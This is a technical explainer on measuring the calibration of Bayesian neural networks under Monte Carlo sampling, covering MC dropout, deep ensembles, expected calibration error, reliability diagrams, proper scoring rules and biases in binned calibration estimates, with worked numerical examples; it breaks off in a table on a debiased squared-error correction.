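# Calibration of Bayesian Neural Networks under Monte Carlo Sampling

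## Confidence, calibration and predictions averaged over sampled weights

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. For example, if it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Neural networks that classify images or documents also give probabilities, and people act on them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the example of a hospital that passes a case to a human doctor whenever the diagnostic network has low confidence. This only works if the network is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

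A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed set. To make a prediction, the Bayesian network uses Monte Carlo sampling: it draws several sets of weights at random, runs the input through the network with each, and averages the results. Its confidence therefore depends partly on how it draws the sets and how many it draws.

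### From scores to a confidence

For each input, a classification network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes gives the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is cat, which has the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability, 0.66. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses the word more loosely in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, where a confidence can be a number on any scale that rises as a correct answer becomes more likely. Calibration needs the narrower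 meaning because it compares confidence with accuracy, which is a share between 0 and 1.

Nothing in this arithmetic makes 0.66 the right number. The softmax guarantees positive outputs that sum to one, and that is all it guarantees.

### Calibration and accuracy

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

When a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 are right. A model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Calibration is defined over a population of inputs and their true labels, so it cannot be judged from a single prediction, which is either right or wrong. No real network is perfectly calibrated, and no finite test set could confirm that one was, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value.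 Researchers therefore group predictions of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size, to get the expected calibration error (ECE).

The condition applies only to the top class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) compares it with a stricter one, canonical calibration, which requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies. Suppose a model gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and fox 0.1 to each of 1,000 pictures, and 600 of them are cats. Its confidence is exactly right. But if the other 400 are all foxes, the dog and fox probabilities are badly wrong and would mislead a user who cared about the second most likely class.

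Calibration also differs from accuracy. Suppose 90% of scans in a screening programme are healthy, and a model ignores the scan and always reports 0.9 for healthy and 0.1 for ill. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time, but it never identifies anyone who is ill. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses this kind of classifier, which repeats the class frequencies whatever the input, to argue against judging the quality of probabilities by calibration metrics.

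The missing ingredient has a name, sharpness, and *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that shows where it enters. With two classes coded as Y = 0 or 1, and f the model's probability for class 1,

mean squared error = Var(Y) − sharpness + miscalibration.

Sharpness is the variance of the true class frequency across the model's different outputs. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between an output and the true frequency among inputs that receive it. In the screening example, Var(Y) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The useless model has zero miscalibration and zero sharpness, so its error is 0.09. A model that gave every ill patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0 would also have zero miscalibration, but its sharpness would be 0.09 and its error would be 0.

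A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. A model that labels every scan correctly but always reports a confidence of 0.6 is underconfident by 0.4. Real networks tend to be overconfident instead. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

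### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well and give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how a single fitted function, extended far beyond the training data and passed through a softmax, can give a probability near 1 that nothing in the data supports.

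The Bayesian treatment keeps the other sets in play. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights w that the modeller chooses before seeing data. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well a given w accounts for the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of the training data. To predict the label y of a new input x, one takes the class probabilities that each possible w would give and weighs them by the posterior:

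p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For neural networks this integral has no closed form, as *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) notes, but random draws can estimate it. Draw T weight samples w₁, …, w_T from the posterior, compute the probability vector for each, and take the mean:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

This mean of T probability vectors is the averaged prediction, and its largest entry is the Bayesian network's confidence. Every sample counts equally in the sum because more probable weights already appear more often among the draws. The lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro include the posterior probability as an extra factor inside the sum, which would count it twice. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses T = 100, while Gal and Ghahramani considered 10 samples enough for a reasonable estimate in one of their experiments.

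The exact posterior of a network with millions of weights cannot be computed in practice, so practical methods usually make a second approximation by sampling from a simpler distribution, written as q(w) in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026). Raising T brings the average closer to the prediction under q, but it does not bring q closer to the true posterior.

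### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap and widespread way of getting the samples. Dropout began as a training technique: at each training step it sets the outputs of a random subset of the network's units to zero, which discourages overfitting. Normally, as Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, explain, dropout is off at prediction time, so that the network works at full capacity. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The procedure is short:

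1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Keep dropout on at prediction time, and run the input through the network. Each unit subject to dropout stays on with a fixed probability and otherwise outputs zero.
3. Repeat with fresh random choices until there are T probability vectors.
4. Average the T vectors and read off the predicted class and its confidence.

Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses one sample of the weights, and Gal and Ghahramani interpret the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference. It leaves the trained network unchanged but requires T passes. Gal and Ghahramani point out that these can run in parallel and take no longer than one pass, which is true if the hardware has enough capacity. Özdemir and colleagues consider the repeated passes a real burden for large models.

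In one of the original experiments, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small network on handwritten digits, then showed it 12 images of a 1 at increasing angles of rotation, with 100 passes for each image. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the upright digit, one class clearly had the highest probability across the passes. Towards the middle of the series, the probability for the leading class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which units were off. A user with only one pass might have seen a very confident 5 and no sign of this variation. The experiment doesn't measure calibration, because a single rotated digit has no accuracy to compare with the confidence.

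The simplest comparison is with a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of the same network, five by default, each on the full training set. The copies differ in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the data, which proved enough to make them usefully different. Their predicted probability vectors are then averaged with equal weight, using the same formula as above. This takes several complete training runs, whereas dropout takes one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and whether it also counts as Bayesian is disputed. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) calls deep ensembles a strong baseline that validly approximates the posterior only in special cases.

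### One input, several confidences

A two-class example with T = 2 is small enough to do by hand. Suppose two dropout passes over the same input give these probabilities:

| | Class A | Class B | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | 0.9 |
| Pass 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | 0.6 |

The averaged prediction is A, with confidence 0.6, which is lower than the confidence of either pass. The mean of the two confidences would be 0.8, but it mixes a probability for A with a probability for B, so it does not correspond to a usable prediction. Averaging the logits before applying the softmax would instead give A a probability of about 0.66.

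The disagreement between the passes reflects uncertainty about the weights (epistemic uncertainty), which should shrink as training data accumulate, according to *JUCAL* (2026). Noise in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty) does not shrink with more data. If 40% of inputs identical to this one belong to class B, more examples will only confirm that proportion. Two passes that each gave (0.6, 0.4) would produce the same average as the passes in the table, so the averaged confidence alone cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

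At least three numbers in the table could be compared with accuracy, and the same network with dropout switched off would give another. The choice can change whether a model is judged well calibrated. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) reports separate scores for the options on detectors of AI-generated political images. For one network, ECE was 0.138 with dropout off, 0.090 for a single random pass and 0.139 for the average of 20 passes. The test set had only 600 images, and something in the study looks wrong, because a correction meant to reduce the log loss (a penalty for giving the true class a low probability) roughly doubled it. The figures are therefore poor evidence that one pass is better calibrated than twenty, but still a fair illustration of how one trained network can get quite different calibration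 scores.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) treats an ensemble as a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bayesian integral and concludes that only the averaged prediction needs to be calibrated. This seems right, since the average is what the system reports and what the doctor in the hospital example would see. Checking each member separately is not enough, because Wu and Gales show that every member can be calibrated while the average is not. The 0.9 and the 0.7 in the table could come from two models whose confidence matches their accuracy over a whole test set, and the 0.6 could still be wrong.

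## How calibration is scored for an averaged prediction

People act on the averaged prediction, so that is the prediction to score. Scoring needs a test set of labelled inputs that played no part in training. It then takes four steps:

1. Form the averaged prediction for each test input from T weight samples, and note its confidence and whether its top class is right.
2. Sort the inputs into bins by confidence.
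3. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Take the absolute gap between the two in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the inputs.

The result is the expected calibration error. Only the averaging in the first step is special to sampling. The rest is the standard recipe for any classifier, which Guo and colleagues write for M bins of equal width as

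ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where n is the number of test inputs, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

Suppose a Bayesian network classifies 1,000 images, and we group them by confidence into five bins, each 0.2 wide. No confidence is below 0.4, so only the top three bins contain images.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Contribution to ECE |
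|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0300 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.02 | 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0030 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.0405, so the confidence is off by about four percentage points on average. The signed gap (accuracy minus mean confidence) over all 1,000 images is −0.0345. It is smaller in magnitude than the ECE because slight underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE has no sign, so readers of a paper that reports only the ECE can't tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The number of bins and the size of the test set also bias the ECE.

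### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and one point or bar for each bin. If predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the points for the two upper bins lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point for the lowest bin lies just above it.

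The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were somewhat too low.

These diagrams can mislead in two ways. First, some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a two-class model that assigns a positive-class probability of 0 to four inputs, one of which is positive, and 1 to four others, three of which are positive. With two bins and points at their centres, 0.25 and 0.75, the model looks perfectly calibrated, although both groups are off by 0.25. Second, as Guo and colleagues mention, the diagram doesn't show how many inputs each bin contains. The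 three points in the worked example would look equally important, even though one represents four times as many images as another. A histogram of the confidences next to the diagram solves this second problem.

### The average of the scores is a different number

Each of the T samples also has its own ECE, and the mean of these T values can be higher or lower than the ECE of the averaged prediction.

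Suppose two weight samples each classify the same 1,000 images into two classes. Each is right on 800 images, and they never misclassify the same image, so both are right on 600 and they disagree on the other 400. If both always report a confidence of 0.8, each has an ECE of 0. Their average has a confidence of 0.8 on the 600 images, all of which it gets right, and 0.5 on the other 400, where ties are broken at random and half the predictions are right. The ECE of the average is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

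If both samples instead always report a confidence of 1.0, each is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.2. The average has a confidence of 1.0 on the 600 images it always gets right and 0.5 on the 400 it gets right half the time, so its ECE is 0.

A paper on sampled predictions has to say which ECE it reports. *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2019) does this. For a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reports an ECE of 29.6% with dropout off and 24.6% for the average of 25 dropout passes.

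### Stricter definitions of calibration

ECE averages over bins and uses only the top class's probability, so it can miss errors in a single bin, for particular predicted classes, or in the probabilities of the remaining classes.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. In the worked example it is 0.05. Suppose the test set had five more images, all with a confidence of 0.35 and all misclassified. The ECE would barely change, from 0.0405 to 0.042, but the maximum error would rise to 0.35. Five images are very little evidence, so I would not rank models by this score, though it is useful for finding a confidence range where calibration is poor.

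Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object to ECE pooling the predicted classes. In their example, a model tells half of all patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the first half and everyone in the second. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is 0, even though confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in each half. Gupta and Ramdas propose the top-label ECE, which computes this gap separately for each predicted class within each bin and equals 0.4 in this example.

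They found a milder version of the problem in a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, accuracy almost matched the mean confidence of 0.545, but it was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. These two figures are imprecise because about 92% of the test images were in the top bin, which leaves around 100 images for each of the other occupied bins and about ten per class. Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Some of that difference must be noise, since splitting the data into smaller groups makes the absolute gaps larger by chance.

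Class-wise calibration covers every class, whether or not the model predicts it. Among all inputs to which the model gives a 0.3 probability of dog, 30% should be dogs. The model that gave cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and fox 0.1 to pictures that included no dogs at all had perfectly calibrated confidence but fails this test. The opposite can happen too, though rarely, as an example with 40 inputs from Silva Filho and colleagues shows:

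| Inputs | Probabilities for A, B, C | Inputs truly in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class A has probability 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 8 of those 20 inputs belong to A, which matches the predicted 40%. Every other class probability in the table also matches the observed frequency. But the top class has a confidence of 0.4 in the first two rows and is correct for only 4 + 3 = 7 of those 20 inputs, or 35%. The model is therefore calibrated for each class but slightly overconfident in its top-class predictions.

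Class-wise errors are also on a different scale from ECE, so one paper's class-wise error can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's ECE. Wu and Gales report both for an ensemble of small networks on CIFAR-100. The ensemble's ECE was 0.116, while its class-wise error, averaged over 100 classes that mostly have probabilities near zero, was 0.003.

The choice of definition can change which correction method looks better. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites two other studies in which temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with one number, did better than a more flexible method when calibration was measured on the top class but worse when it was measured class by class.

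The strictest condition is canonical calibration of the whole probability vector, which is the most desirable property in principle but close to useless as a test. If each probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten, far more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Gupta and Ramdas consider canonical calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a calibrated model from a clearly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes.

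### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Proper scoring rules avoid binning altogether. They score each prediction against the label that actually occurred and then average over the test set. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true class probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Two strictly proper rules dominate the literature:

log-likelihood = log p(true class)

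Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A higher log-likelihood is better. Many papers report its negative, called the log loss or negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. Lower is also better for the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 in this form. Some papers halve it, and *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides it by the number of classes, so the same predictions on ten classes can have a Brier score of 0.2 in one paper and 0.02 in another.

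ECE is not proper, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, and so the earlier screening model that ignored every scan gets a perfect score. ECE also takes no account of how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the true probabilities for a group of inputs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, as in an example that Silva Filho and colleagues use:

| Forecast | ECE | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
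|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.34 |

Both forecasts have the same, correct confidence. The log loss on each input depends only on the probability given to its true class, but the wrong forecast still has a higher loss over the whole group because it halves the probability of a class that a fifth of the inputs belong to.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

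Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, not on the model. Resolution corresponds to sharpness in the earlier formula for the mean squared error. Reliability, despite its name, corresponds to miscalibration, so a lower value is better. These terms are now summed over all classes, which doubles each one when there are two classes.

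An example from Silva Filho and colleagues has ten inputs in three classes. Four inputs receive the forecast (0.9, 0.1, 0), and their true class counts are 3, 1 and 0. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and their counts are 1, 3 and 2. The overall class frequencies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.640. Resolution is 0.123 and reliability is 0.195, so the Brier score is 0.640 − 0.123 + 0.195 = 0.712. Replacing each forecast with the true frequencies in its group would remove the 0.195. Recalibrating these two forecasts cannot reduce the remaining 0.517, which would require a model that separates the classes better.

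The log loss and the Brier score differ most on rare events and confident mistakes. An input whose true class gets a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, about the same as the total for 65 inputs whose true class gets 0.9. If the probability is zero, the log loss is infinite. The Brier score never exceeds 2 for one input, but it hardly responds to errors in small probabilities. If a model estimates a 1% risk as 0.1%, its expected Brier score rises by only 0.00016, while its expected log loss rises by 0.014. This is a good reason to report the log loss for a model that predicts a rare disease.

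Neither rule isolates calibration. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its log loss on the test images rose during part of the training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was giving worse probabilities even as it classified more images correctly. Either number alone would have misled a reader, so it makes sense to report accuracy and ECE alongside a proper score.

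With weight samples, one can again either score the average prediction or average the samples' scores. In the earlier example, two dropout passes gave class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If A is the true class, the mean of the two log losses is 0.65, while the log loss of the average prediction is 0.51. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.32. Both scores are convex functions of the predicted probabilities, so the averaged prediction never scores worse than its samples do on average. ECE has no such guarantee, since two perfectly calibrated samples can have a miscalibrated average, as shown earlier.

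In regression, where the network predicts a number, interval coverage replaces ECE. 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, and *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) reports this check for Monte Carlo dropout before and after a correction. Intervals can reach any coverage if they are wide enough, so *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) evaluates regression with the interval score, which also penalises width. This comparison on 22 drug-property datasets uses the Brier score for classification.

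### Entropy, mutual information and the uncertainty calibration error

All the scores so far treat the averaged prediction like the output of an ordinary network. They do not use the disagreement between samples, which is the extra information that sampling provides.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability vector is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) uses this normalised entropy of the averaged dropout prediction as its measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the average splits into two parts, which Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, presents as the standard decomposition for Bayesian methods:

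entropy of the average = average entropy of the samples + mutual information

The average entropy of the samples stands for label noise (aleatoric uncertainty). The mutual information stands for uncertainty about the weights (epistemic uncertainty), and it is zero when all the samples agree. Applied to the two passes from before, this separates cases that the averaged confidence could not:

| Passes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
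|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

(The first row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

Neither entropy nor mutual information is a calibration score. They are properties of the predictions alone, and someone still has to compare them with what actually happened. Laves and colleagues proposed such a comparison, the uncertainty calibration error (UCE). It follows the recipe for ECE, but sorts the inputs by normalised entropy instead of confidence, and compares the mean entropy in each bin with the error rate:

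UCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |err(Bₘ) − uncert(Bₘ)|

By this standard, 20% of the predictions with a normalised entropy of 0.2 should be wrong. Their results used 25 dropout passes and 15 bins, before and after temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | ECE before | UCE before | ECE after | UCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 24.6% | 30.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
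| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | 24.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

In the first row, the correction left the confidence almost perfectly calibrated but reduced the UCE by less than a third, probably because entropy is not an error rate. A two-class model that is right 90% of the time at confidence 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its error rate is 0.10 and its normalised entropy is 0.47, so its UCE is 0.37. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.9 implies an entropy between 0.14 and 0.24, depending on how the rest of the probability is divided, which is still above the error rate of 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a high UCE, and reducing the UCE can make its confidence less well calibrated. I don't think UCE should be used as a measure of calibration, at least with few classes. UCE also depends only on the averaged prediction, so it would be the same for both rows of the table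 of passes above.

In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) argue that minimising UCE ignores the curved relationship between confidence and uncertainty, and they measure the distance from a theoretical curve that links the two. They also discuss a simpler score, accuracy versus uncertainty, which uses a threshold to divide predictions into certain and uncertain. The score is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. They criticise it for counting slightly excessive certainty the same as extreme certainty. A model with 95% accuracy also scores 0.95 if all its predictions are counted as certain, even though none of its mistakes have been identified.

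### Is the uncertainty about the weights itself calibrated?

Two papers from 2026 examine whether the spread of the samples is informative. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) considers two-class models that output a mean probability m and a variance σ², for example the mean and variance over an ensemble. Each input x has a true probability f(x) of belonging to class 1. The model is second-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same m and σ², the true probabilities have mean m and variance σ².

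Their illustration uses the famous drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. Set A consists of such drawings, and people see a vase in each one half the time. Set B is an equal mixture of clear vases and clear faces that the model has not yet learned to tell apart. The right mean is 0.5 for both sets. The right variance is 0 for set A, where every true probability is 0.5, and 0.25 for set B, where each is either 0 or 1.

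With one label per picture, the two sets look identical, since half the labels are "vase" in each. A second, independent label separates them, because two people both answer "vase" for a quarter of the pictures in set A and for half of those in set B. In general, the share of inputs where both labels are 1 estimates the mean of f(x)², which should equal m² + σ². Ciosek and colleagues define the second-order calibration error as the average gap between m and the true mean, plus the average gap between m² + σ² and the true mean of f(x)².

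Without some extra structure, estimates of this error might not become more accurate even with unlimited data. Adding a little random noise to the model's two outputs provides that structure by smoothing the relationship between outputs and labels enough for polynomials to fit it well. The estimation error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of doubly labelled inputs, and this is provably the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to the model with the noise added. A more serious obstacle is that the usual image benchmarks have only one label per image.

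Hoarau's test requires only one label, but it is weaker than its name, epistemic calibration, suggests. It groups inputs by the full set of sampled predictions instead of by their average. In each group, the average squared distance between the sampled predictions and the true frequency of class 1 should equal the variance of the samples. But the average squared distance of the samples from any number is their variance plus the squared distance of their mean from that number. The variance cancels from both sides, so the test only requires the mean to equal the true frequency in every group.

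This test is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives class 1 an averaged probability of 0.7 for 1,000 inputs. For half of them, the samples agree closely and 80% of the inputs belong to class 1. For the other half, the samples disagree and only 60% belong to class 1. The overall frequency is 70%, so ordinary calibration is perfect, but Hoarau's test detects an error in both halves. It can't detect an error in the spread alone. A model that reported a variance of 0.25 for the ambiguous drawings in set A would pass because its mean of 0.5 is correct, but would fail the test of Ciosek and colleagues.

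In Hoarau's main experiment, on compressed CIFAR-10 images with one class against the rest, Monte Carlo dropout and a close relative that switches off individual connections did well. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods whose spread is meant to be a variance of this kind. Since the variance cancels, I read this as evidence that dropout's averaged probabilities stayed calibrated at different levels of disagreement, not that the amount of disagreement was right. The grouping is also difficult in practice because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of samples, so Hoarau has to use a few coarse ones.

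## Errors in the calibration score itself

A model's ECE on a test set differs from the ECE it would have on unlimited data for two reasons. Wide bins let positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel, which makes the score too low, while bins with few items have gaps that arise by chance, which makes it too high. Drawing more weight samples corrects neither error, because 100 weight samples on 1,000 test images still give only 1,000 averaged predictions to compare with 1,000 labels.

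### Wide bins hide gaps

Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds 200 images. The model assigns 100 of them a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92 right, and it assigns the other 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 88 right. Its confidence is off by ten points in both groups, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

Cancellation like this can only lower the score. Let r(c) be the accuracy at confidence c, minus c. The true ECE is the mean of |r(c)| over all inputs, whereas binned ECE first averages r(c) within each bin and then takes the absolute value. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so in every bin

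|mean of r(c)| ≤ mean of |r(c)|.

Weighting both sides by each bin's share of the inputs and summing over the bins gives binned ECE ≤ true ECE. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) uses the same argument for models that predict a continuous quantity.

Binning can hide a large part of the error. For any choice of bins, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* constructs a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. It also reports results for a real network on ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) whose confidences had already been corrected. The network's measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. Part of such a rise can be chance error, because finer bins hold fewer images.

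### Small bins create gaps

Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of nₘ items with confidences near p. Each item is right with probability p, so the observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/nₘ). Unless the bin is very small, this variation is roughly normal, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected chance gap is therefore

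√(2p(1−p) / (πnₘ)).

With 15 equally full bins and p near 0.8, the perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 1.2% on a test set of 10,000 items (667 per bin) and about 3.9% on 1,000 items. On 600 items, the size of the test set in Gardoș's deepfake study, it would get 5.0%. Published rankings often depend on differences of one or two percentage points.

The floor depends on where a model's confidences lie, so it may not cancel when two models are compared. In the CIFAR-10 example from Gupta and Ramdas, 92% of the 10,000 test images were in the top bin, where p(1−p) is small. If accuracy there was 98%, the floor was about 0.4%. Laves and colleagues reported 0.5% for a corrected network on the same benchmark, so this score could detect almost no further improvement. Averaging over weight samples lowers the confidence on images where the samples disagree, which moves predictions out of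 the top bin and raises the floor. An ordinary network and a Bayesian one can therefore have different floors on the same test set.

Subtracting the floor does not correct the score, because chance adds little to it when the true gaps are large. In a bin with a large true gap, chance makes the measured gap sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and the two mostly balance out. With 1,000 items and 15 bins as above, a model that is overconfident by 5 points everywhere scores about 5.8% and a perfect one scores 3.9%, so a real difference of 5 points looks like a difference of about 2.

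Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure errors in the calibration score. They built a simulated model with a known true error by fitting one curve to a real network's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They then drew many artificial test sets from this model and compared the average score with the true error. For a perfectly calibrated model with the confidences of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a million test sets of 200 items gave scores systematically well above the true value of zero. In other simulations, binned ECE was too high or too low depending on the number of bins, and the best number of bins increased with the size of the test set.

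### Equal-count bins

The simplest remedy is to choose bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of items. Equal-width bins leave few items in the middle-confidence bins, where p(1−p) is largest, so gaps due to chance are largest there. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates for every binned score they tried. They measured the root of the average squared gap, which gives more weight to those sparse bins than ordinary ECE does. Equal-count bins need no extra assumption, but gaps can still cancel inside them.

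The number of bins still has to be chosen. Roelofs and colleagues propose starting with two equal-count bins, adding one at a time, and stopping just before accuracy first falls from one bin to the next. This sweep assumes that true accuracy never decreases as confidence rises, so any dip must be noise. They tested it on ten image networks by using each score to choose among three correction methods. The choice matched their reference answer for three networks with binned ECE and for seven with the sweep. Ten networks is a small sample, and the reference answer came from fitted curves.

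### Subtracting the chance error

For squared gaps there is a neat correction, which *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* takes from meteorology. A bin's squared gap is too large by the variance of its observed accuracy, on average, and the data give an estimate of that variance:

debiased squared error = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · [gapₘ² − accₘ(1 − accₘ)/(nₘ − 1)]

Here are the three occupied bins from the earlier example with 1,000 images:

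| Bin | Images | Squared gap | Expected from chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.00250 | 0.00012 | 0.00238 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.00090 | 0.00081 | 0.00009 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.00040 | 0.00164 | −0.00124 |

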